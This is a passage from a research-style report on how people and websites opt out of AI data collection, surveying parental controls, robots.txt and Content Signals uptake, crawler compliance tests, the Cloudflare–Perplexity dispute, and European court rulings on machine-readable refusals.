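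Some people are happy for developers to train chatbots on their chats, and a ban would override their choice for the sake of people who object.

The argument that settings respect people's different wishes is strongest for those who make a choice. Everyone else gets the company's default, which for training usually gives the company more data. A company can also respect different wishes by asking users before it trains on their data, as Anthropic did until 2025. Either way, the settings have to work. A parent who links accounts and relies on alerts that never arrive may watch less closely than one who has never heard of the controls.

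### How states, courts and legislators responded

American states have sued OpenAI despite its parental controls, beginning with Florida on 1 June 2026. The first page of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page about parental controls and responds, "Not so." The state alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT easily accessible to children without parental consent or adequate age checks, and trains on users' conversations by default. Florida seeks civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13.

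Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wrote that the child, not the parent, controls whether any protections apply, according to the Northeast Herald's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026). He exaggerated, because a linked teenager could not switch off the content restrictions, but the teenager could refuse or end the link.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). They allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. All the allegations may concern events before the teen version of ChatGPT appeared in August, according to Fortune's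 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), though the states doubt that the new version is any safer.

The states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading their customers. These laws give voluntary controls some legal force. No American law required OpenAI to promise parents alerts, but because it advertised them, it can face penalties if they don't work. Courts have not yet ruled on these claims, and companies could respond by promising less.

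In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the companion chatbot law, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly to take a break. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might in effect ban children from using chatbots. That outcome fits the survey experiments on voluntary programmes described earlier, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's controls caused the veto, since technology companies had also lobbied against the bill and Newsom gave a different reason.

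Australia decided that settings were not enough for social media. Since December 2025 it has required platforms including Instagram to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, and parents cannot consent on a child's behalf.

In the United States, lawsuits have done more than legislation to make Meta's promises binding. In August 2026, the company agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The same month, a New Mexico court ordered it to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots. The settlement bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

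## How many websites use the crawler controls

Only Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI know how many people change their settings, but anyone can count the websites that refuse AI crawlers, because robots.txt files are public. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that 94% of 12 million sites served a file with at least one instruction in July 2025. Far fewer use the file to refuse AI crawlers, with estimates ranging from under 1% to 60%, mainly because researchers have studied very different sites.

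### How researchers count opt-outs

Researchers use archives to follow sites over time. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly copies of robots.txt files going back to 2016, taken from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Liu and colleagues took theirs from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web and lets anyone download the result. Other researchers fetch the files themselves, which avoids gaps in the archives but shows only what was in place on the day of the visit.

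A more important difference between the studies is which sites they include. Longpre and colleagues started from the domains behind three public collections of AI training text. Liu and colleagues used 40,455 sites that had stayed among the world's 100,000 most popular for two years. Richard Fletcher's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, for the Reuters Institute, covered the 15 most used online news sources in each of ten countries. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared news sites that a rating organisation judged reliable with sites it judged misleading. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of software and finance companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Lawenda came closest to covering a country's whole web.

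| Sites counted | Date | What counts as opting out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any signal refusing AI training | 0.70% |
| Czech sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any signal refusing AI training | 3.82% |
| Random Slovak domains (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any signal refusing AI training | 4.30% |
| Start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | Blocks a training crawler | 3.2% |
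| Popular sites ranked below the top 5,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 2024 | Fully blocks an AI crawler | 8–10% |
| Popular sites in the top 5,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 2024 | Fully blocks an AI crawler | 12–14% |
| Leading news sites in ten countries (Reuters Institute) | End of 2023 | Blocks OpenAI, or all crawlers | 48% |
| Reliable news sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | Fully blocks an AI crawler | 60.0% |

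Different definitions explain a little of this spread. Some sites ban every crawler, including search engines. Fletcher counted these sites as blocking AI, while Liu and colleagues left them out because the owner may not have had AI in mind. Lawenda also left them out, and including them would raise the range for the five countries from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%.

The choice of sites has a much larger effect, even within a single study. Lawenda notes that Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most training text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. The first figure is more relevant to developers losing text to opt-outs, and the second to estimating how many site owners have used the control.

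### The rise in blocking from 2023

Longpre and colleagues measured how much text was restricted rather than how many sites. In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one AI-related crawler supplied about 1% of the text in the three collections. By April 2024 they supplied 5–7%, and among the largest domains the share rose from under 3% to 20–33%. A site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted, so other developers could still take some of this text. In the largest domains of C4, a collection made by Google, sites barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3%, Google's AI token from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%.

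Many owners also forbid crawling in their terms of service. Such bans covered about 45% of the text in C4, but they often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt, and most crawlers do not read them. Terms that specifically prohibit AI training or text mining are much rarer on ordinary sites. Lawenda estimates that they appear on fewer than one site in a thousand in each of the five countries.

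News publishers reacted fastest. Fletcher found that 79% of leading news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked them more often (57%) than outlets that had always been online (31%). Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reliable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60%.

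Among popular sites, Liu and colleagues saw a surge in the use of crawler controls after OpenAI announced GPTBot and a second, smaller rise after August 2024. The second rise coincided with the EU's AI Act coming into force and with a draft code that would require signatories to respect robots.txt. The prospect of legal backing may have made a voluntary control seem more worthwhile, though the timing does not prove a connection.

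### Five national webs in 2026

Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from recent Common Crawl data, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Of these, 45,837 (1.33%) refused AI training. The study counted robots.txt rules that name AI crawlers, newer machine-readable signals, and plain-language statements in a few standard files.

Lawenda then worked out who had written each refusal by comparing the files with web companies' templates and looking for identical copies. The results depend heavily on whether a company refuses AI training by default or leaves that choice to the site owner.

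| Company | Setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (online shops, Poland) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (online shops, mainly Czech and Slovak) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3–67.0% in its three main markets |
| Cloudflare (managed robots.txt) | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.32–2.09% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

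Most Czech sites that refuse AI training do so through one default, Shoptet's template. Of every 10,000 Czech sites on the list, 382 refuse, and the template accounts for 78% of those refusals, or about 298 sites. Without those refusals, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's 0.70%. This assumes that none of these shops would have opted out on their own, which is slightly too strict but probably close to correct.

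Shoptet seems to have added the refusal in late summer 2026. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that none had the line in mid-August and 23 had it by mid-September. The Czech opt-out rate therefore probably more than quadrupled within weeks, without any action by most shop owners.

National law explains much less. The Czech and Slovak provisions differ in wording, but the two countries show nearly the same pattern because Shoptet serves both. In Lawenda's statistical model, accounting for platforms reduces the gap between Czech and German sites from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. The model compares only five countries, so the law may still have some influence.

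Lists derived from Common Crawl also miss some sites that opt out, because its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt and a site that blocks it tends to drop off the list. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered name. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs, and the rates for other countries are probably too low as well.

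This gap affects the table above. Cloudflare's managed file bars CCBot, and of the 47 Slovak sites in the random sample that used the file, 46 were absent from the list. The true share of Cloudflare's customers who switch it on must therefore be higher than Lawenda's maximum of 2.09%. Even ten times that figure would be far below the rates for Shoptet and IdoSell.

### Delegated consent

Delegated consent, in which a platform or hosting company makes the choice for its customers, accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs in Lawenda's study, depending on the country. After setting aside near-identical files, Lawenda found that only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had files their owners seem to have written themselves.

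Courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision under EU copyright law. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg attributed an image agency's reservation of rights to the photographer because the agency held a licence from him. It is harder to attribute a platform's default to a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page. Developers could argue that a default refusal does not express anyone's wishes, much as American advertisers did when Microsoft planned to turn on Do Not Track by default.

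If a platform writes no refusal into its customers' files, their sites stay open to AI crawlers without the owners having decided anything. A developer that disregards default refusals because the owners didn't choose them therefore has little reason to treat default silence as permission. Lawenda suggests that platforms could instead ask each new customer whether to refuse AI crawlers, which records a real decision, or keep the default and explain clearly how to change it.

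### Why popular sites opt out more often

In each of the five countries, sites in a worldwide popularity ranking were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. The difference remained after Lawenda adjusted for country, platform and the use of Cloudflare.

Large sites have staff who know what robots.txt is and lawyers who follow copyright disputes. They also have more to protect, since a developer might pay for a newspaper's archive but not for a plumber's home page. Blocking also varies with a site's reliability. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that only 9.1% of misinformation sites barred any AI crawler, and that reliable sites blocked more often than misinformation sites of similar popularity, except among the very largest. Publishers of misinformation may want AI models to repeat it.

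Robots.txt gives an incomplete picture because a site can also refuse to serve a crawler. When the same researchers visited under the name ClaudeBot, the name of Anthropic's training crawler, 25.6% of misinformation sites and 24.8% of reliable sites refused the request. All of these sites had answered the same request when the researchers sent it under a name of their own, so the refusals were a response to the name ClaudeBot. A count based only on robots.txt would have classed most of the misinformation sites that refused as open to AI.

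### What a low opt-out rate can mean

Some website owners are content to let AI crawlers visit. Mehri and colleagues found that 467 of 569 start-up sites named no AI crawler, and only three (0.5%) blocked one that serves AI search. Young companies want customers to find them, and their pages are mostly marketing. Of the 18 sites that blocked a training crawler, 15 did not block AI search crawlers, so some companies use the separate crawler names as developers intended. Mehri and colleagues run a business that helps companies appear in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data.

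Other website owners do not know that they can refuse AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would be likely to use it. Over 97% of all the artists wanted some way to block AI crawlers. The researchers recruited through professional networks and online groups, where worried artists are probably over-represented, so the survey is better evidence that many motivated artists do not know about robots.txt than of what artists in general want.

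Of the 38 artists who knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over the file. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than 78% used one of eight hosting services. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, did not let artists edit robots.txt and blocked no AI crawlers. Carbonmade did not let artists edit the file either, but it blocked two AI-related crawlers on all the sites it hosted.

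Among artists who used Squarespace, 17% had turned on its switch for blocking AI crawlers, compared with 0.19% of all Squarespace sites in Lawenda's five countries. The two studies covered different places and years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people who care about AI training will use a switch if they can find one. Even so, most of these artists had left it off, although almost all artists surveyed wanted protection.

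Fear of losing visibility is harder to measure. At the end of 2023, half as many leading news sites blocked Google's AI token as blocked OpenAI. Fletcher suggested that publishers might worry about their place in search results, even though the token does not affect it. OpenAI's earlier launch and greater prominence could also explain the difference. Owners of small sites have a similar worry. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol, Cloudflare describes their choice as allowing AI training or losing discoverability. There are no figures yet for Google's new search control, where opting out affects visibility more directly.

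The same proposal cites a Pew Research Center study of American web users in March 2025. People who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. A website owner who sees visits falling could respond by refusing AI crawlers, or by trying to make sure the site appears in AI answers.

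Site owners who opt out often block less than they may think. Among sites that bar AI crawlers by name, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, name only one company's crawlers. Between 47% and 82% let CCBot collect their pages for Common Crawl, a frequent source of AI training data. If a shop blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not CCBot, Common Crawl can still add the shop's pages to a public archive that OpenAI or anyone else can download.

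### Sites that removed their blocks

Fletcher found no news site that lifted a block during 2023, but licensing deals soon led some publishers to do so. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced agreements with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. Some of these agreements require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages.

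Some removals are harder to explain. More than ten sites owned by Future, the publisher of TechRadar, dropped their GPTBot rules in May 2024, but Future's chief executive said that August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. Liu and colleagues thought private deals were possible in cases like this. They also found 79 sites that explicitly allowed GPTBot, including right-wing misinformation sites and shops that may have wanted traffic from chatbots.

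Large publishers can use a block as an opening position in a negotiation. When they get what they wanted and remove the block, the opt-out rate falls. The data don't distinguish a small site that never blocked anyone from a publisher that OpenAI is paying. According to Cloudflare figures cited in *terms.txt*, GPTBot is now the AI crawler that sites most often block by name and also the one they most often allow by name.

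### Newer signals and their uptake

A robots.txt rule lets an owner refuse a particular crawler, but not a particular use of a page once a crawler has collected it. Cloudflare's Content Signals, launched in September 2025, cover three uses: search, AI answers and AI training. An owner can write "yes" or "no" for each or leave it out, which expresses no preference. This line allows search and refuses training, whichever crawler visits:

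```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Allen wrote in *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy* that customers had already turned on Cloudflare's managed robots.txt for more than 3.8 million domains, and that the company would add a content signals line to all of them. The line left out the signal for AI answers because Cloudflare did not want to guess what those customers preferred. The policy text also declares any refusal to be a reservation of rights under the EU copyright directive, which gives the refusal a stronger claim to legal effect in Europe than a bare request.

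Content Signals now make up 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones, almost entirely because Shoptet chose that format. Opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany still mostly name individual crawlers. In Mehri and colleagues' sample, 4.6% of the start-up sites had a Content-Signal line.

Few websites use the other formats. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) was designed for reserving rights under European law, and an owner can put it in a file, in a page's code or in the data sent with each page. Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on 1 to 173 domains per country. DeviantArt's "noai" tag appeared on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, according to Liu and colleagues.

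A developer is meant to check Spawning's ai.txt when downloading each picture or video for training, so an owner could change their mind even about files that a dataset already lists. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, examined about 4 million domains and found that robots.txt remained dominant, with AI-specific permission files only emerging, mostly on technology sites. Developers have little reason to read a new type of file that few sites publish, which in turn gives owners little reason to publish one.

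Cloudflare could change these numbers faster than any new format, because it handles traffic between many websites and their visitors. Customers still have to turn on its managed file in the security settings, according to Cloudflare's *Managed robots.txt*. Since July 2025 the company has also required owners of new domains to choose whether to block AI crawlers in its network. A year later, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that every customer could set separate rules for search, AI agents and training.

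In August 2026 Cloudflare introduced Bot Preference Sync, which rewrites a site's robots.txt to match those settings. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that it covers both free and paying customers, and that domains funded by advertising now disallow AI training by default. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, notes that the three settings cannot express a rule for one particular crawler. A publisher that has licensed its articles to OpenAI and wants to keep everyone else out needs such a rule.

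In July, Southern (2026) warned in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that new defaults due on 15 September could block Googlebot on sites that refuse training, which would have removed those sites from Google Search. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and stay in search. Lawenda's figures for Cloudflare, collected a month later, cover the managed file that owners switch on themselves, so they do not show how far the new defaults have spread.

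## Whether crawlers obey, and what courts do when they do not

A line in robots.txt has an effect only if the crawler's operator acts on it. The technical standard for the file, as quoted by Mehri and colleagues, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), an American paper on contract law, reports that most generative AI companies claim their crawlers respect robots.txt, and adds that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal. Researchers have compared these claims with server logs, and a few courts have started to rule on what legal effect a refusal in robots.txt has.

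### Two ways to test a crawler

Liu and colleagues built two small test websites. The robots.txt file on one banned every crawler, and the file on the other banned the AI crawlers on the researchers' list by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages so that crawlers would find them, and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. They judged whether a crawler obeyed by whether it fetched pages after reading robots.txt. They also checked that each visitor's network address matched the company it named.

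Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed: OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the crawlers of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. Most of the other crawlers on the list never visited, so the test doesn't show whether they obey.

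In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied logs of 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their own institution, including requests from 130 bots that gave a name. On one busy site, they swapped in three versions of robots.txt, each stricter than the last, and compared each bot's behaviour across them. A bot that behaves the same under every version is probably not acting on the file.

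Crawlers complied less as robots.txt rules became stricter. Search engine marketing tools complied most, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data collectors fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

The two studies give different impressions partly because they covered different bots. Most of Liu and colleagues' nine visitors were training crawlers from large companies, several of which were defending copyright suits. Kim and colleagues' 130 bots included all sorts of scrapers. Impersonation also affects the results, since any program can call itself GPTBot. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the disobedience recorded for otherwise compliant bots to impostors. Both studies also miss disobedience by developers' crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, because these do not show up as AI crawlers.

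Liu and colleagues also used new pages that were forbidden from the first day, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the rules on pages that bots already collected. Some crawlers keep an old copy of robots.txt for a while, so they can break a new rule while still following the old ones.

Liu and colleagues' test is the better evidence on whether big developers' declared training crawlers obey a ban, because they checked addresses, but it covered only two tiny sites. Kim and colleagues' study is more useful to a site owner who wants to know whether robots.txt will keep scrapers out.

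### Pages fetched to answer a user

Both studies date from when training crawlers attracted most of the attention. AI assistants also fetch pages when somebody asks a question. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's figure that such fetches grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025.

In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their sites, which barred it in robots.txt. It requested that file and fetched nothing else, as OpenAI then promised in its documentation. Meta's assistant did the same.

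Chen and colleagues repeated part of this check between September and November 2026. They put a unique code on each page of two servers they ran, then asked AI services about those pages through the companies' APIs. Each URL they sent included a tag for the service they were asking, so they could tell which service a visit came from, whatever name the visitor gave.

| Developer | Documented policy on fetches for a user | What researchers observed |
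|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | robots.txt rules "may not apply" | Obeyed in November 2024; did not request the file in autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic | Obeys robots.txt, with no exception for users' requests | Had requested the file within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| xAI | Does not mention the subject | No request for the file that researchers could trace to xAI |
| Meta | One of its fetchers ignores robots.txt | Obeyed in November 2024, under a different crawler name |

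The servers in the 2026 test allowed all crawlers, so no crawler broke a ban. But a fetcher that never reads the file can hardly follow it unless OpenAI gives it a copy collected by another of its crawlers, which seems unlikely given OpenAI's current documentation.

OpenAI therefore narrowed this control between 2024 and 2026 without needing anyone's agreement. A newspaper that listed ChatGPT-User in 2024 may still have that line in its robots.txt file, but OpenAI no longer promises to follow it. This is the clearest case so far of a developer reversing a crawler control, and site owners could easily have missed it.

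OpenAI's reason is that a person starts each visit. A web browser does not consult robots.txt either, and Google has long exempted tools such as feed readers, which fetch pages a user has subscribed to. The standard does not settle the matter because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it never makes clear what counts as a robot.

One fetch can serve more than one person, which weakens the comparison with a browser. Chen and colleagues asked about one code on a page from one account, then about a different code on the same page from another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second question correctly without a new request to the server, so they had stored the page and reused it for a different customer. Answers could lag behind changes to a page by half an hour to a day or more. This looks more like a small search index, which robots.txt has always covered, than a browser. Publishers who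 charge AI companies per fetch are also paid only once for each fetch, however many people get an answer from it.

Crawlers run by outside companies have a worse record. ChatGPT's store offers apps that fetch web pages through their makers' own crawlers. Liu and colleagues found 23 of these crawlers, of which 20 never requested robots.txt and only one read and obeyed it properly. Search Engine World, a trade site, later gave twelve assistants their own private web addresses, checked its server logs, and called the usual assurance about big providers "mostly wrong".

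PPC Land reports a 2026 finding by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about scraping. Some of these visits are consistent with developers' own policies, such as OpenAI's, but they still go against what the site owners asked for.

OpenAI documents that it honours a refusal of OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, but makes an exception for ChatGPT-User, which visits pages on behalf of users. PPC Land also points out that a site refusing both gives up its place in ChatGPT's search and may still get visits from ChatGPT-User. Refusal may reduce ordinary readership too. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

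### Answers that come through a search engine

An AI developer's own crawler can obey robots.txt while the developer's chatbot still repeats the page. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies and served every visiting program a slightly different version. If one crawler read that Alice came from New York, another read that she came from Los Angeles, and a chatbot later placed her in Los Angeles, the researchers knew that the second crawler had supplied the page.

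The researchers got usable answers from 18 chatbots. Ten repeated details that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, a smaller search engine. Some of these arrangements are public, such as Claude's use of Brave, but they found no public documentation for others, including Perplexity's use of pages collected by Googlebot. Six chatbots repeated text that the sites had served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers.

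The researchers then took half the sites offline and put a complete ban in the robots.txt of the rest. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both. Seiden and colleagues do not call this a violation, because search engines had indexed all the sites before the ban. In this experiment, a ban added after indexing had very little effect over two weeks. The researchers did not test sites that had banned crawlers from the start.

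An assistant's answer is therefore poor evidence of whether its own crawler obeyed. *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by tracing assistants' web access beyond the visible answer. Some systems may not need the page at all, because they can take titles, addresses and snippets straight from search results, according to a study by the marketing firm BuzzStream reported in PPC Land. A publisher that wants to prevent this would have to leave the search index, and few could withstand the loss of search traffic.

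### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known accusation of evasion came from Cloudflare in August 2025. Its customers had complained that Perplexity, an AI search company, still reached their pages after they refused its crawlers. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents, which it described in detail. According to Cloudflare, when a site turned away Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from a program that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. *terms.txt* summarises the finding as "undeclared user agents and rotating source networks". Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

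Perplexity rejected this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page because a user has asked about it is not a crawler, so rules for crawlers should not apply.

Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection against bots and had announced a way to charge AI crawlers only a month earlier. But its experiment was well designed. It used pages that no search engine had indexed, so Perplexity could not have obtained their content through someone else's index, the innocent explanation that applies to most of Seiden and colleagues' results. Perplexity's point about BrowserBase affects how many requests it was responsible for, but doesn't explain how it answered questions about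 forbidden pages.

There is real disagreement over the argument that fetching a page for a user differs from crawling, and OpenAI has since adopted much the same position for ChatGPT-User. But the argument can justify only ignoring robots.txt. Because blocking a crawler goes further than asking it to stay away, the argument doesn't justify presenting the crawler as Chrome to a site that has blocked it under its declared name.

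Later evidence on Perplexity is mixed. In spring 2026 Seiden and colleagues traced its answers to PerplexityBot and Googlebot and found no disguised browsers. But their sites had no technical blocks, so Perplexity had no reason to disguise its crawler. Reddit sued Perplexity in October 2025, alleging that it obtained Reddit's posts through Google's search results.

Chen and colleagues have since documented similar behaviour at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Its fetcher identified itself as a browser on a Mac and sent a median of six requests per question, compared with one for OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests came from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 the researchers checked at random, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them. The researchers are academics with no blocking product to sell, and they released their code,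 so anyone can rerun the tests.

### Why nobody outside Google can test Google-Extended

All these tests depend on requests that a web server can record. Tokens such as Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended produce no separate requests, because the usual search crawler visits either way. Liu and colleagues conclude that any later change in what such a token means is "at the sole discretion of the crawling organization".

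Planted text, as in Seiden and colleagues' experiment, would not settle whether Google honours the Google-Extended token. Suppose a newspaper disallows the token, publishes an invented fact, and asks Gemini about it a year later. If Gemini's answer omits the fact, Google may have kept its promise, or it may have trained on the page and the model may not have retained a detail that appeared once in its training data. If the answer includes the fact, Google may have broken its promise, or another site may have copied the article.

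Grounding in the Gemini apps is a little easier to check, because a planted phrase could appear in an answer within days. Such a test might catch a breach, but it could not show that Google complies in general. It also doesn't cover training, which is what most owners who list the token have in mind. Checking training requires someone to inspect Google's own systems, as the CMA now can in the UK.

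### Blocking instead of asking

Website owners who do not trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can block them. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked requests that used the names of Anthropic's crawlers. In December 2024, Cloudflare launched Robotcop, a tool that converts a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules, which block crawlers that disregard the file.

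A block works only if the site can tell who is visiting. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's one-click option against AI bots, it blocked 17 AI crawler names. Cloudflare did not publish the list, so the researchers worked it out by sending requests to their own site. Because bots can easily fake or drop their names, Cloudflare has promoted Web Bot Auth, a system in which bots sign their requests cryptographically. A signature proves that a visitor calling itself GPTBot comes from OpenAI. It does not expose a bot that claims to be a person using Chrome, although sites could treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion.

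### European courts on what counts as a refusal

In the EU, a valid refusal removes a developer's right to mine a work without permission, so courts have to decide which refusals are valid. So far they have mostly considered what form a refusal must take.

In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B list of images, for downloading one of his pictures from an agency's website to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs, but in ordinary language. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg said, without having to decide the point, that such language may be machine-readable. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, whom Lawenda quotes, called that view "contrary to Recital 18" of the directive.

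The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It said that whether a refusal in plain language is enough is disputed, and that the law does not require a particular technology. It named robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol among the forms under discussion. It did not accept that software could have acted on the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION collected the picture. On that reasoning, the same terms might count as a valid refusal today, since language models can now read them.

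Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October. Its judgment could matter to many owners who have written their objections in prose. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025), a law paper, describes sites that do this in robots.txt itself, listing terms of service and prohibited uses at the top of the file in comment lines that robots skip automatically.

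DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, and in October 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers did not sufficiently reserve their rights. If other courts agree, a newspaper that bans GPTBot and ClaudeBot has reserved its rights against OpenAI and Anthropic at most, and a company whose crawler it has never heard of could mine its pages freely. The newspaper could ban all crawlers but would then disappear from search. A general signal against AI training, such as Cloudflare's, avoids this choice, although no court in these cases has ruled on one.

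A Hungarian case about a search engine that had indexed a website reached the appeal court in Budapest, which accepted in December 2024 that an owner can use robots.txt to object in machine-readable form. This is compatible with the less favorable Dutch ruling, because a robots.txt file can be an acceptable form of refusal and still fail to name the right company. Neither ruling binds courts in other countries.

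In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether training a language model involves reproducing works, and whether the EU's text and data mining exception covers it. If training involves no reproduction, developers would not need the exception for that step and an owner's refusal would have little effect on it, though they would still have to copy pages to collect them. If training does involve reproduction and the exception does not cover it, developers would need permission whether or not the owner had refused. The case was still pending in October 2026.

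Website owners might also be able to exclude mining through their sites' terms. Lawenda notes that the directive stops contracts from overriding some of its copyright exceptions, but not the general mining exception. The terms would still have to bind the company that sends the crawler, which may never have agreed to them.

None of these European rulings penalised an AI developer for ignoring robots.txt. The defendants were a dataset maker, a news-monitoring service and a search engine. So far, developers whose crawlers disobey such instructions have faced more risk from publicity and blocking than from the courts.

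### The EU code and the missing list

Under the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt when they collect training data. They also promise to respect other suitable machine-readable signals, not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and to give rightholders a contact point for complaints. The code encourages signatories that run a search engine to make sure that refusing AI training doesn't harm a site's place in search.

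OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Both xAI and Meta are still bound by the AI Act's duty on rights reservations. Signing the copyright chapter does not settle anything in court either. Lawenda points out that, under the code's own terms, adhering to it is not the same as complying with copyright law, and refusals made by other appropriate means remain effective.

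The commitment covers training, so it does not clearly apply to an assistant that looks up a page for a user. OpenAI could sign the code and still exempt ChatGPT-User from robots.txt, even though traffic from such lookups has grown fast.

It is also unclear which signals besides robots.txt developers must read. The Commission's consultation on its list of accepted protocols closed in January 2026. Until the list is published, developers can argue that a less common format is not used widely enough to count, and owners have to guess which format a court will accept. The delay favours robots.txt, which everyone supports but which only lets owners specify crawlers and paths.

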